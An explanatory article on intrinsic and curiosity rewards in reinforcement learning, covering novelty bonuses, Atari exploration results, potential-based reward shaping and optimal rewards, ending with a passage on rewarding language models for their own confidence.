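| Missing information, or a model too simple for the problem | Yes | No, if the predictor can represent the target |
| Training that fails to find the best predictor | Yes | Yes |

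A random outcome like a coin toss soon stops earning a reward because the target is a fixed function of the screen in front of the agent. The predictor only has to match the target's output for a picture of heads or of tails, which it soon learns to do, and doesn't have to predict how the coin will land. Television static is harder to learn because every picture of it is new, so the agent can still find an endless supply of unfamiliar screens even though the target is free of noise.

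Burda and colleagues tested how much the choice of prediction problem mattered by making their agent predict the random network's output for the next screen, and changing nothing else. Its average score in the game *Montezuma's Revenge* fell from 8,152 to 400. The game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, so an agent near a doorway could not predict whether one more step would take it through. The altered agent kept going back and forth between two rooms because the prediction errors it was rewarded for there never went away.

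The target network never adapts, so the designer has to rescale the screens to make the network's outputs vary enough to be useful. The typical size of the bonus also changes during training, so Burda and colleagues divided the bonus by a running measure of how much its returns varied.

They also counted the novelty bonus the agent could expect after the game ended. Suppose a player attempts a difficult jump toward a secret room. If dying ended all future novelty, the player would be too reluctant to take the risk, even though dying only means starting again. But if the game's own rewards were counted this way, an agent could learn to collect an easy early reward, die on purpose and repeat. The agent therefore estimated the novelty and game returns separately and added them. In tests without game rewards, counting the bonus past death led the agent to more rooms.

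### Novelty within an episode

A lifelong novelty bonus gives the agent no reason to return to a place once it is familiar, even if that place leads to somewhere the agent has never been. *Never Give Up* (Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020) added a second kind of novelty that resets at the start of every episode. A room the agent has visited thousands of times in earlier episodes counts as new the first time the agent enters it in the current one.

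The agent has an *episodic memory*, which is empty at the start of each episode. At every step, a network turns the current observation $x_t$ into a short list of numbers, its *embedding* $f(x_t)$, and stores it. The bonus depends on how close the latest embedding is to its nearest neighbours in the memory:

$$r_{\text{episodic}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_i K\big(f(x_t),f_i\big)}+c}$$

The similarity $K$ is 1 for identical embeddings and about 0.001 for two embeddings a typical distance apart, and $c$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The sum works like a visit count in which a similar but not identical state counts as a fraction of a visit. With ten neighbours, all at a typical distance, the bonus is about 10. If one of the ten is an exact match, the bonus falls to about 1, and if all ten are, it falls to 0.32, so an agent that stands still soon earns little.

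Random network distillation supplies the lifelong part. The agent compares the predictor's current error with its running average, and computes

$$\alpha_t=1+\frac{\text{error}-\text{average error}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

It then multiplies the episodic bonus by $\alpha_t$, limited to between 1 and 5. A screen whose error is two standard deviations above average triples the bonus. Since the multiplier never goes below 1, lifelong familiarity can't switch off the episodic bonus, which gives the agent its name.

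The novelty reward depends on which observations have similar embeddings. Badia and colleagues trained the embedding with the same kind of inverse model as Pathak's curiosity module, so that it keeps information that helps identify the agent's last action. They tested it in a maze where every piece of wall changed colour at random at every step, so the agent was unlikely to see the same picture twice. There was no task reward, and walking into a wall ended the episode. With the trained embedding, the agent explored each branch as far as it could and then went back to explore the others. With an untrained random embedding, or with ordinary random network distillation, it learned to avoid the walls but did not explore. It could get a steady supply of new pictures by moving back and forth between two squares.

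The embedding is trained on pairs of consecutive observations, so it may leave out effects that take longer to appear. Hou and colleagues also object that episodic methods give too much reward early on, when the memory holds little to compare with, and can waste many steps on random or uninformative states.

Because the episodic bonus never fades, an agent trained on it will always spend some of its effort exploring. Badia and colleagues therefore trained 32 policies in one network, each with a different weight on the bonus, from 0 to 0.3, and used the policy with a weight of 0 to play for points. In *Pitfall!*, this agent was the first to get a positive score without human demonstrations or hand-made features. In a version with a single policy, removing the lifelong multiplier lowered the average score in *Montezuma's Revenge* from 8,700 to 3,000 but raised it in *Pitfall!* from 9,400 to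 15,200. One possible reason is that *Pitfall!* shows a timer, which makes every screen a little new.

A single network had trouble learning policies with opposite aims. *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with an empty room containing a coin that gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. A policy that plays for points goes straight to the coin, while an exploring policy avoids it and visits the rest of the room. As the weight on the bonus grew, the policy that played for points increasingly failed to get the coin. Agent57 kept the Never Give Up bonus but used separate networks to estimate the value of the bonus and of the game's rewards, which made it much more robust. A controller also chose which of the 32 policies to run in each episode, based on their recent game scores.

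Agent57 was the first agent to beat the average human benchmark in all 57 games of the standard Atari set, but it needed 78 billion frames to beat the last one. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) gives scores for *Alien*, in which the human average is 7,128. Agent57 scored 3,094 after a billion frames and 252,890 after 90 billion, while the later agent MEME scored 41,049 after 200 million.

### Montezuma's Revenge

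Researchers measured much of this progress on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game about exploring a pyramid full of traps. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains that to earn its first reward, the agent must climb down a ladder, jump to a pole and then to a platform, climb down again, jump over an enemy and climb another ladder to a key. The first level has 24 rooms. DQN, the network that had learned many other Atari games, scored 0 after 200 million frames.

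| Agent | Year | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| DQN, no bonus | 2015 | 0 |
| DQN with pseudo-counts | 2016 | 3,705 |
| Random network distillation | 2018 | 8,152 |
| Go-Explore, two versions | 2019 | 43,763 and 666,474 |
| Never Give Up | 2020 | 10,400 |
| Agent57 | 2020 | 9,352 |
| Average human | | 4,753 |

These agents had different amounts of training and sometimes different rules, so small differences in the table mean little. Some of the early failure was also unrelated to exploration. Burda and colleagues point out that even a random player finds the key every few hundred thousand steps, and that later agents could reliably score about 2,500 without any novelty bonus.

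Pseudo-counts still made a clear difference. Bellemare and colleagues' agent consistently got through 15 rooms within 50 million frames, and one run scored 6,600 points. Two years later, random network distillation became the first method to beat the average human score without demonstrations or access to the game's internal memory. Its best run visited all 24 rooms and scored 17,500.

Once Burda and colleagues' agent had collected the rewards it knew how to get, it would jump back and forth over a moving skull or step on and off disappearing bridges. The researchers suspect that these situations stayed novel because they are hard to reach and survive. The agent also rarely finished the level, because the last room is behind two locked doors. The level has four keys and six doors, and each key works only once, so the player must leave two easier doors closed and give up the points for opening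 them. The bonus for saving keys was too small to make up for that loss.

*Go-Explore* (2019) abandoned the bonus and got much higher scores. Its agent keeps an archive of situations it has reached, returns to one of them, and explores from there. The best run scored over 18 million. *First return, then explore* (2020) describes how the counter rolled over when the score passed one million, which the software treated as a penalty of a million points. No agent before Go-Explore had scored nearly enough to trigger this bug. With the bug fixed, the agent beat the human world record of 1.2 million.

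Never Give Up and Agent57 remained far behind. Their results also varied a lot between runs. When Badia and colleagues reran Never Give Up to compare it with Agent57, it averaged 19,094, with a standard deviation of 12,628. Unusually, one of Never Give Up's exploring policies scored higher in this game than the policy that played for points. Scores above 16,000 require reaching the second level, which takes a long series of moves that bring no immediate gain.

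Mhammedi and Cohan (2026) argue in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* that training a policy to seek novelty is wasteful because the bonus keeps changing while the policy is still learning to reach it. Their program runs many copies of a game with random actions. When a copy dies, it jumps to the position of the surviving copy with the highest score or, if scores are tied, the largest error from random network distillation. They then train a policy on the best routes. They report needing about a tenth as much play to explore as agents trained on a bonus, and achieving the best scores in *Montezuma's Revenge*, *Pitfall!* and *Venture* without game-specific knowledge. The method requires a simulator that can return to any earlier position, which a real-world robot doesn't have.

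Other recent work keeps the internal reward but changes what it is for. Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, train an agent called Wayfarer to learn features that change slowly as it plays, such as which part of the pyramid it is in. For each feature $u$, the agent learns one skill that raises it and one that lowers it. The reward for the first is simply

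$$u(x_{t+n})-u(x_t)$$

If a feature is −1 in one group of rooms and 1 in another, crossing between them earns a reward of 2. The agent can then choose a whole skill, such as crossing to the other rooms, as a single action. Lintunen and Machado report the best results on ten hard Atari games among agents that learn from one stream of play, with some of the largest gains in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

A bonus that helps in this game may not help in others. The single-policy version of Never Give Up scored −9.4 in *Pong*, while the same agent without a bonus scored 20.9. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) compares several bonuses across Atari games.

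### New compared with what?

Each method compares the present situation with something different, so they can disagree about what is new:

| Method | A situation is new if... | What can differ between two agents with the same history |
|---|---|---|
| Exact count | the agent has seldom been in this exact state | Nothing |
| Pseudo-count | a density model still changes a lot when it learns from this screen | The density model |
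| Random network distillation | the predictor has had little practice on similar screens | The predictor and the random target |
| Episodic novelty | its embedding is far from those stored in this episode | The embedding |

Suppose an agent returns to a familiar room in a new episode, and the walls have changed colour. An exact count treats the screen as new, but a good density model may treat it as familiar because most of the picture is the same. The episodic bonus is high on the first visit of the episode because the memory contains nothing similar, but another colour change would not raise the bonus if the embedding leaves out colour.

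Methods from 2025 and 2026 address different rows of this table. *SUN* (2026) returns to something close to counting. When the agent stores a new situation, the algorithm counts the stored situations near it and adds one to each of their counts. A situation with three neighbours gets a count of 4 and a novelty score of ¼. When the agent chooses a goal, it can look up this score with very little computation, and it combines novelty with an estimate of whether it can reach that goal.

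Several others try to fix random network distillation. Its bonus depends partly on luck, since random weights can make the starting error larger for one new screen than for another. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) addresses this by drawing the target's outputs from a normal distribution and computing the bonus from their statistics. This allows an analysis of how the bonus shrinks, but the analysis assumes that the distributions for different states are independent, which is doubtful for similar states. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) replaces the single random target with a distribution of targets and finds that this matters for reliable exploration. *Adventurer* (2025) uses a network that learns to generate images like those the agent has seen. Its novelty score combines two of the network's errors because neither was enough by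 itself to separate familiar screens from new ones.

*Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) applies random network distillation to a language model that is learning to solve mathematics problems with checked answers. Each layer used has its own small target and predictor networks, which take the model's activations as input. Because the bonus depends on these activations as well as on the predictor, two models could write the same solution and receive different bonuses, even if both runs used identical target and predictor networks. Using several middle layers gave a cleaner signal than using the last layer alone. The full training method did better than DAPO, an existing algorithm for this kind of training, with every novelty bonus tried.

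## Why are such rewards uncommon in standard reinforcement learning?

Most agents learn from a reward that depends only on the world and on what they do, even though researchers have known how to build curiosity bonuses since the early 1990s. Mathewson (2024), in *The Reward Problem*, notes that most research presumes a meaningful reward is available at every moment. A person usually programs that reward as a function of the agent's observations and actions. Rewards that depend on internal states are uncommon partly for mathematical reasons and partly because of how researchers build and compare agents.

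### The theory assumes a fixed reward

The Bellman equation for the three-room corridor has exactly one solution because the rewards stay the same while the agent learns, but a bonus for surprise changes during learning. Suppose the agent has already learned the right values for its task, and the designer then adds a surprise bonus for moving from room 1 to room 2. The bonus is 4 the first time and halves each time after that. After every walk, the agent sets its estimate for room 1 to the bonus it just received plus 0.9 × 9, the discounted value of room 2.

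| Walk | Bonus received | New estimate for room 1 | What the next walk will earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 12.1 | 10.1 |
| 2 | 2 | 10.1 | 9.1 |
| 3 | 1 | 9.1 | 8.6 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 8.6 | 8.35 |

The estimate is always too high, because it includes a bonus that the agent will not receive again in full. Most agents' estimates lag further behind, because each update moves them only part of the way toward the latest result. If each visit moves the estimate 10% of the way, an old error takes about 22 visits to shrink by 90%.

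Stored experience adds to the problem because the bonuses saved with it go out of date. Many algorithms, including DQN, keep past steps in a memory and learn from each of them several times. The first walk stays in that memory with its bonus of 4, although the same move would earn only 0.004 after ten walks. The designer can recompute the bonus whenever the agent replays a step, but this means running the predictor again each time.

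Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) write in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* that hardly any curiosity or novelty bonus can be written as a function of a single step, as the ordinary theory requires. They add that if a reward is unstable over time, we can't expect a value function that ignores time to converge.

We can restore the theory by adding the learner's internal state $z$ to the state of the world. The same room with an untrained predictor and with a trained one then count as two different states, each with its own fixed reward:

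$$v(s,z)=\max_a\Big[R(s,a,z)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,v(s',z')\Big]$$

Here $z'$ is the learner's internal state after it learns from the step. Planning with belief-dependent rewards already works this way, with the belief as $z$.

The problem is that including the agent's internal state greatly increases the number of states. If the corridor agent stores one probability for each of the six combinations of room and direction, rounded to one of ten levels, the three rooms become 3 million states. A network with a million 16-bit weights has $2^{16{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings, and an agent that keeps learning will hardly ever return to the same one. If $z$ covers the whole learner, it also includes the value function, which would have to take its own weights as input and predict how they will change.

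Designers therefore usually leave $z$ out and accept estimates that lag behind the changing bonus. This can work well if the bonus changes slowly. If the bonus fades to zero and the agent keeps learning, its estimates can still settle at the values for the task alone. The same problem arises with a bonus based on exact visit counts, which also shrinks but depends only on the history, not on the agent's internal states.

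### The reward is supposed to state the task

Sutton and Barto advise designers to use the reward to tell the agent what to achieve, not how. A curiosity bonus goes against this advice because it encourages a way of finding the goal. It can also change which policy is best.

Suppose an agent stands between a door and a noisy screen that it can never learn to predict. Going through the door earns a task reward of 1 and ends the episode. Watching the screen earns a bonus of 0.25 at every step, forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, these bonuses add up to 2.5, the same total as for the endless coin flips.

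The best policy is to watch the screen and never do the task. If the agent watches for $n$ steps and then leaves through the door, its return is $2.5-1.5\times0.9^n$. This increases with $n$, so watching for another step is always better than leaving.

The designer could multiply the bonus by a number below 0.4, which would make the door worth more than the screen. But the safe multiplier depends on the problem. With a discount of 0.99, the screen would be worth 25, so the multiplier would have to be below 0.04. If the discount is 0.9 but the door is 20 steps from the screen, the door is worth only 0.12 to an agent at the screen, and the multiplier would have to be below 0.05. The designer seldom knows these numbers in advance, and a very small bonus may not help the agent find the door.

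A fading bonus does much less damage. If the bonus for watching halves at every step, the agent does best by watching for two steps and then leaving. Each step of delay loses it 0.1, which is less than the first two bonuses (0.25 and 0.125) but more than the third (0.0625).

Ordinary rewards often break the textbook's rule as well. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 experts and found that 92 per cent had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. They then asked 30 experts to train an agent in a small grid world, and 53 per cent wrote reward functions whose best policy did not perform the task. Many of these experts treated the reward as a rating of each action and forgot that the agent adds the rewards up. For example, an agent that gets a small reward for every step on which it isn't thirsty may stay at the water and never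 eat.

Booth and colleagues also point out that Sutton and Barto's own textbook departs from the rule. The book's Dyna-Q+ algorithm adds a bonus of $\kappa\sqrt{\tau}$ for an action the agent has not tried for $\tau$ steps, where $\kappa$ is a constant.

### Bonuses that leave the best policy alone

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a kind of bonus that can't change the best policy. The designer gives every state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its *potential*, and the bonus for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is

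$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Suppose the hall has a potential of 0 and the spot in front of the screen has a potential of 0.5. Walking up to the screen gives the agent a reward of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Each step of watching then gives 0.45 − 0.5 = −0.05. If the agent watches forever, these rewards add up to −0.45, discounted to the moment it set out. If it returns to the hall instead, it receives −0.5 one step later, which also discounts to −0.45, so the total is 0 in both cases.

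The proof works because nearly everything cancels out. Over an episode of $N$ steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

$$(\gamma\Phi_1-\Phi_0)+\gamma(\gamma\Phi_2-\Phi_1)+\dots=\gamma^N\Phi_N-\Phi_0$$

where $\Phi_n$ is the potential at step $n$. The term $\Phi_0$ depends only on where the agent starts. If the episode never ends, the other term shrinks to 0, and if it does end, the designer can set the final potential to 0. Every policy's return from a given state therefore changes by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best.

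A good potential can still speed up learning greatly. If the designer uses the corridor's true values, 8.1, 9 and 10, as potentials, every correct move earns a total reward of 0. Turning left earns −0.81 in room 1, −1.71 in room 2 and −1.9 in room 3. The agent can then recognise a mistake immediately, without waiting to see when it reaches the exit.

Curiosity bonuses don't usually have this form, because they depend on what the agent has learned as well as on its state. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues extended the theorem to potentials that can depend on anything, including the agent's whole training history, as long as the terms left over after the cancelling don't depend on the agent's current action. They also found a simple way to convert an ordinary bonus. The agent receives the bonus as usual until the last step of the episode, and then pays all of it back with interest:

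$$F'_{N-1}=-\sum_{n=0}^{N-2}\frac{F_n}{\gamma^{\,N-1-n}}$$

If an agent receives a bonus of 0.25 at each of three steps and the episode ends on the fourth, the bonuses are worth 0.68 at the start, with a discount factor of 0.9. The final penalty is 0.93, which is also worth 0.68 when discounted by $0.9^3$, so it cancels them. The proof requires that a bonus not depend on the agent's later actions, which holds for prediction error and random network distillation.

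An agent that fully understood this arrangement would have no reason to collect the bonus. The bonus helps only because the deduction that cancels it comes late, so the agent explores for a while before it learns that exploring earns nothing overall. Forbes and colleagues regard this delay as an advantage, but acknowledge that in an easy environment the agent may learn to ignore the bonus before it has solved the task.

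They tested the method in a grid world where the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The bonus depended on how often the agent had visited a position during the episode. In one version of the converted bonus, they subtracted the average bonus from each step to keep the agent from associating the end of an episode with a large penalty.

| Bonus | Small bonus: training steps needed | Small bonus: final episode length | Large bonus: training steps needed | Large bonus: final episode length |
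|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.95 million | 35.9 | Never learned | 634.8 |
| Ordinary | 1.46 million | 37.3 | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| Converted | 2.29 million | 37.1 | Never learned | 634.7 |
| Converted, average subtracted | 1.67 million | 36.4 | 1.26 million | 51.2 |

The discount was 0.99 with the small bonus and 0.995 with the large one, so the agents without a bonus also differ. In the harder setting, the last version learned almost five times as fast as agents with the ordinary bonus. In the easier setting, agents with the ordinary bonus learned fastest but took slightly longer routes.

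This bonus was an exact count, so it depended only on the agent's history. In a second test, an agent with a bonus from random network distillation had to walk along a cliff to a goal. The bonus distracted the agent so much that it never reached the goal. When the bonus was converted and the average subtracted, the agent did as well as one without a bonus.

### Do the guarantees survive in harder games?

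Cancelling all the bonuses at the end is much harder in a long episode, because the required penalty grows exponentially with the delay. With a discount factor of 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 1 from the first step requires a penalty of about 23,000 a thousand steps later. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that an agent with the converted bonus never scored a point in *Montezuma's Revenge*, which has long episodes. They ran each version only once, but the size of the penalty explains the failure well enough.

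They also tested two other methods that preserve the best policy. The first, from *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), generalises the conversion so that it can subtract each bonus sooner. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the best delay was a single step, and the agent still did worse than one with the plain bonus from random network distillation. The second method shrinks the bonus steadily to zero. That agent did well at first, but its score fell quickly as the bonus neared zero halfway through training, and it never recovered.

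These results suggest that the agent still needed the bonus late in training. Forbes, Wang and colleagues therefore designed a method that can leave some of the bonus in place indefinitely. The agent estimates its future task rewards and its future bonuses separately. The method changes a bonus only when that bonus would make a worse action look as good as a better one, or the reverse.

In the example with the screen, suppose the agent's current policy is to go straight through the door. Watching for one step first would reduce its task return from 1 to 0.9, but the bonus of 0.25 would raise the total to 1.15. The method cuts the bonus to just under 0.10, so the total stays just under 1. The agent still receives something for watching, but not enough to change its choice. A potential-based bonus can't reward watching in this way, because its total has to be the same whatever the agent does.

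Three versions of the method beat the earlier policy-preserving methods in *Montezuma's Revenge*. The best version, which introduces the corrections gradually as the agent's estimates improve, also beat the plain bonus over 20 runs ($p = 0.038$). This is modest evidence from one game. The proof assumes that the value estimates are accurate and that the learning algorithm settles only on policies that no small change would improve. Neither assumption holds for a neural agent early in training.

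In 2022, Eric Chen and colleagues trained an agent on the sum of task reward and bonus, but required it to earn as much task reward as a second policy trained without the bonus. The algorithm reduces the weight on the bonus when the agent falls short and can raise it again when the agent doesn't. Chen and colleagues reported consistent gains across 61 Atari games. Forbes and colleagues object that the method needs extra networks and computation, and doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

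A designer can also avoid the conflict by keeping exploration and the task apart, as Never Give Up does with its separate policies.

### The environment returns the reward

Software reinforces the habit of leaving internal states out of the reward. In Gymnasium, a widely used library of test environments, the agent's program sends an action to the environment, which returns an observation, a reward and a signal of whether the episode has ended. The environment never receives the agent's weights or activations, so it can't compute a reward from them. A researcher who wants such a reward has to add it in the training program.

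When the reward doesn't depend on the agent's internal states, the same environment works with an agent that uses a table, a small network or a very large one, and even with an agent whose internals nobody can inspect. Every agent also gets the same reward for the same behaviour, so their totals are comparable. Under an internal-state reward such as a bonus for prediction error, an agent with a larger predictor might receive smaller bonuses because it predicts better, and its total could then be lower even if it played just as well.

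Such rewards also make comparisons within a single study harder to interpret. When a researcher removes part of a network to test whether it helps, a bonus that depends on the network's activations changes too, so a worse result could come from the change in the reward or the change in the learner. Booth and colleagues raise a similar concern about any reward function tuned to one algorithm, since another algorithm may do badly only because the reward doesn't suit it.

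The solution is to use different numbers for training and for evaluation, as Burda and colleagues did in their study of curiosity. Barto and colleagues also write that the learning algorithms do not depend on what generates the reward, which could be an observer who sees only outward behaviour or a mechanism that monitors the agent's internal workings. Access to the agent's internal states is a more serious limit. Reading a concept from a network requires the network's activations and a reliable probe, and training on the probe's output may make the probe less reliable.

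### Did the field put the reward in the wrong place?

In 2025, the researchers Yoav Goldberg and Hadi Vafaii criticised the convention that the reward comes from the environment. *Can Intrinsic Rewards Save RL?*, an essay that agrees with them, argues that no animal has direct access to the world. Its brain receives electrical signals from nerve cells and has to infer what is out there. For example, the brain constructs colour from light. The essay concludes that an animal must likewise infer its rewards from changes in the world, so the mechanism that produces them belongs in the agent.

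Part of this dispute is about words, since Sutton and Barto's rule places the reward outside the agent's control, not outside its body.

But if an agent has to infer its reward, the reward depends on its beliefs, which is a substantive difference. Two agents with the same history could then draw different conclusions and receive different rewards, and either could be wrong. An agent might also learn to draw whichever conclusion gives it the most reward, which Sutton and Barto's rule is meant to prevent. Goldberg and Vafaii therefore need to explain what would stop an agent from biasing its inferences in this way.

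The essay then argues that curiosity bonuses don't solve the problem, because human curiosity is not a search for surprise. The night sky is among the most predictable things we see, yet people have studied it for thousands of years. In another example, credited to Rosa Cao, a stone produces an endless, perfectly steady stream of blood. A bonus for prediction error would fade within a day or two, but a scientist might spend a lifetime trying to explain the stone.

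This is a good objection to rewarding prediction error in what the agent happens to see, but a weaker one to rewarding information gain. An agent that considers several explanations of the stone learns nothing more by watching it, since they all predict the same steady stream of observations. But it could expect to learn a lot by cutting the stone open, and a reward for information gain would encourage that. The agent would first need to represent those explanations, though, and a network that only predicts the next image may never do so.

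### Uneven gains and easier substitutes

Designers would probably accept these complications if the bonuses reliably helped. In 2020, Adrien Ali Taïga and colleagues tested whether they do by adding several bonuses to the same learning algorithm, an improved version of DQN called Rainbow. The bonuses included pseudo-counts, Pathak's curiosity module and random network distillation. They compared these with *ε-greedy* exploration, in which the agent takes a random action in a small fraction of steps.

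The bonuses raised scores in *Montezuma's Revenge*, but across the hard exploration games they gave no meaningful advantage over random actions. In games that are easy to explore, the bonuses that worked best in *Montezuma's Revenge* often did worse than random actions, even when the researchers tuned them for those games. Training for a billion frames instead of 200 million did not help in the hard games. Taïga and colleagues concluded that earlier progress on *Montezuma's Revenge* may have come more from changes to the agents' architecture than from better bonuses.

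Two later agents, Never Give Up and Agent57, complicate this verdict. They did well in several hard games, including *Pitfall!*, but they changed much more than the bonus. Results also depend heavily on the bonus's size. When Forbes, Wang and colleagues halved the starting bonus in one version of their method, the agent learned faster in *Montezuma's Revenge*. They suspect that the standard size is too large, and the original work on random network distillation did not compare it with others. A bonus of the wrong size can therefore look less effective than it could be, and finding a good size takes many extra runs.

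Simpler methods often meet the same need, such as starting with estimates that are too high. If the corridor agent begins by expecting a return of 20 from every action, each action it tries turns out worse than expected, so it moves on to those it hasn't tried. This encourages exploration without any extra reward, though it is harder to do with a neural network, where changing one estimate also changes others.

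Another common method is to add an *entropy term*, which discourages the policy from settling on one action too early. In the corridor, a policy that goes right half the time has an entropy of 1 bit, and one that goes right nine times out of ten has 0.47 bits. Many algorithms add this term to the *loss*, the quantity that training reduces by adjusting the weights. This makes the policy less predictable in the states the agent visits, but it doesn't train the agent to seek out states where its policy will have high entropy.

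Some algorithms, such as soft actor-critic, which is popular for robot control, do count entropy as part of the reward. Two agents with the same history can then receive different rewards because they chose the same actions with different probabilities. By the same-history test, this standard algorithm uses an internal-state reward, though hardly anyone describes it that way.

An *auxiliary loss* gives the network something else to learn alongside the task, such as predicting the next observation. Training changes the weights to reduce the prediction error wherever the agent already is, whereas a curiosity bonus uses the same error as a reward, which sends the agent to places where the error is high. An auxiliary loss can therefore help an agent learn more from the experience it has, but it helps much less if the agent never reaches the exit.

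### When a different reward serves the designer better

All the worries about changing the best policy assume that the agent could find the best policy in the first place. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, dropped this assumption. In the searches that Barto later drew on, they asked which reward leads a particular agent to the highest *fitness*, their term for the designer's goal. The *optimal reward* for an agent $A$ is

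$$r^*_A=\arg\max_{r\in\mathcal R_A}\;\mathbb E_{E}\;\mathbb E_{h\sim\langle A(r),E\rangle}\big[F(h)\big]$$

To evaluate a candidate reward $r$, we let the agent learn from $r$ for its whole life in an environment $E$, then score the resulting history $h$ with the fitness function $F$. The optimal reward is the candidate with the highest average score across environments. The candidates $\mathcal R_A$ include the reward based only on fitness, so the optimal reward can never do worse than that one, and the experiments show when it does better.

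In the first experiment, an agent lives for 75,000 steps in a grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness is the number of steps on which it isn't hungry. Eating satisfies it for one step, but it can't eat while thirsty, and after a drink it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, and the best was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
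|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Water does not directly increase fitness, but this reward penalises thirst by 0.04 while the agent is hungry. Every reward function that beat the best hunger-only reward included such a penalty. The size of the penalty mattered because some rewards made quenching thirst so attractive that the agent neglected to eat.

In a 2010 paper with Jonathan Sorg, Singh and colleagues put the food in boxes. The agent had to open a box and eat on the next step, before the food escaped. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps. The best of 54,000 reward functions made opening a box slightly more rewarding than doing nothing, so the agent practised on the empty boxes and was ready when the food appeared. It then ran back and forth between the two boxes, while an agent rewarded only for eating spent most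 of its time waiting near one of them.

The clearest result comes from a third experiment, in which the agent is a bird that looks for worms at the ends of three corridors. The bird can't see a worm until it gets to it, and when it eats one, the next appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The agent learns a model of its world and uses it to plan at every step, but the model treats the agent's current observation as the whole state, so it can't represent that a worm is unlikely to be where the agent has just looked.

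The candidate reward functions combined a reward for eating with a bonus of $1-1/c$, where $c$ is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same situation. The bonus is 0 if the agent repeats an action immediately and 0.95 if it repeats the action after 20 steps.

| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on the bonus | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
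| None (random moves) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

An agent rewarded only for eating worms, which was exactly what the designer wanted, did far worse than one that moved at random. Its model predicted worms in places where it had found them before, so it typically ate about one and then got stuck. The best reward gave the bonus almost seven times the weight of eating, which kept the agent moving systematically from corridor to corridor. The theory doesn't allow for a bonus that changes at every step, as this one did, but the agent planned again with the latest values.

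A potential-based bonus could not have helped this agent, because the agent already worked out the best policy for its model, and such a bonus leaves that policy unchanged whether the model is right or wrong. Singh and colleagues conclude that these bonuses are of limited use when an agent can't reach the truly best policy. They also cite Eric Wiewiora's proof that a potential-based bonus has the same effect as changing the agent's initial value estimates, which the agent gradually corrects. In the experiment with the empty boxes, the effect of such a bonus could have worn off before the food arrived.

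A short planning horizon has a similar effect. If the corridor agent looks only one step ahead, it picks a direction at random in rooms 1 and 2, because neither direction leads to an immediate reward. Its average return from room 1 is 5.8. If the designer adds a bonus of 1 for entering a new room, the same agent walks straight to the exit and earns a task return of 8.1. An agent that could plan all the way to the exit would earn 8.1 without the bonus, so rewarding something other than the task can help more when the agent is more limited.

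This is a strong argument against the rule that the reward should only specify the task, but it supports internal-state rewards less directly. Hunger and thirst belong to the body, and the time since an action was last taken depends only on the history, so all three experiments used behaviour-based rewards. An internal-state reward would have a further advantage if it could respond to the agent's actual limitation, for example by giving more reward where the agent's own model is unreliable. The experiments did not test this.

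The optimal reward also depends on the agent. Booth and colleagues adapted the world of food and water and compared 5,196 reward functions while changing the discount, the learning rate or the learning algorithm. Some reward functions that led to high fitness in one setup led to low fitness in another, and the rankings from different setups were largely uncorrelated. A designer who found the best reward for one agent might therefore have to repeat the search after changing only the agent's learning rate.

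## What happens when a language model is rewarded for its own internal signals?

Internal-state rewards are practical for language models because the model already computes probabilities and activations for every word it writes, so a reward based on them takes almost no extra computation. Training on checked answers requires known solutions or test programs, and human judges cost even more. Researchers have tried rewarding a model for its confidence in its answers and for the output of a probe on its activations.

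### A reward for confidence

At each step, a language model gives a probability to every *token* (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, train a model on a measure of confidence called *self-certainty*. It is the average distance between the model's probabilities and a uniform distribution $U$, which gives every token the same probability:

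$$\text{self-certainty}(o|q)=\frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{i=1}^{|o|}D_{\text{KL}}\big[U\,\|\,p(\cdot|q,o_{<i})\big]$$

Here $q$ is the question, $o$ is the reply, $|o|$ is its length in tokens, and $o_{<i}$ is the part of the reply before token $i$. Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence at that step is

$$\tfrac12\ln\frac{0.5}{0.9}+\tfrac12\ln\frac{0.5}{0.1}\approx 0.51$$

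in natural units, or nats. If the model gives both tokens a probability of 0.5, the divergence is 0. Other researchers use negative entropy instead, which behaves differently near certainty:

| Token probabilities | Self-certainty (nats) | Negative entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | −0.69 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.51 | −0.33 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 1.61 | −0.06 |

Negative entropy can't rise above 0, while self-certainty keeps growing as the model assigns an unlikely token less and less probability. Neither measure depends on whether the answer is correct.

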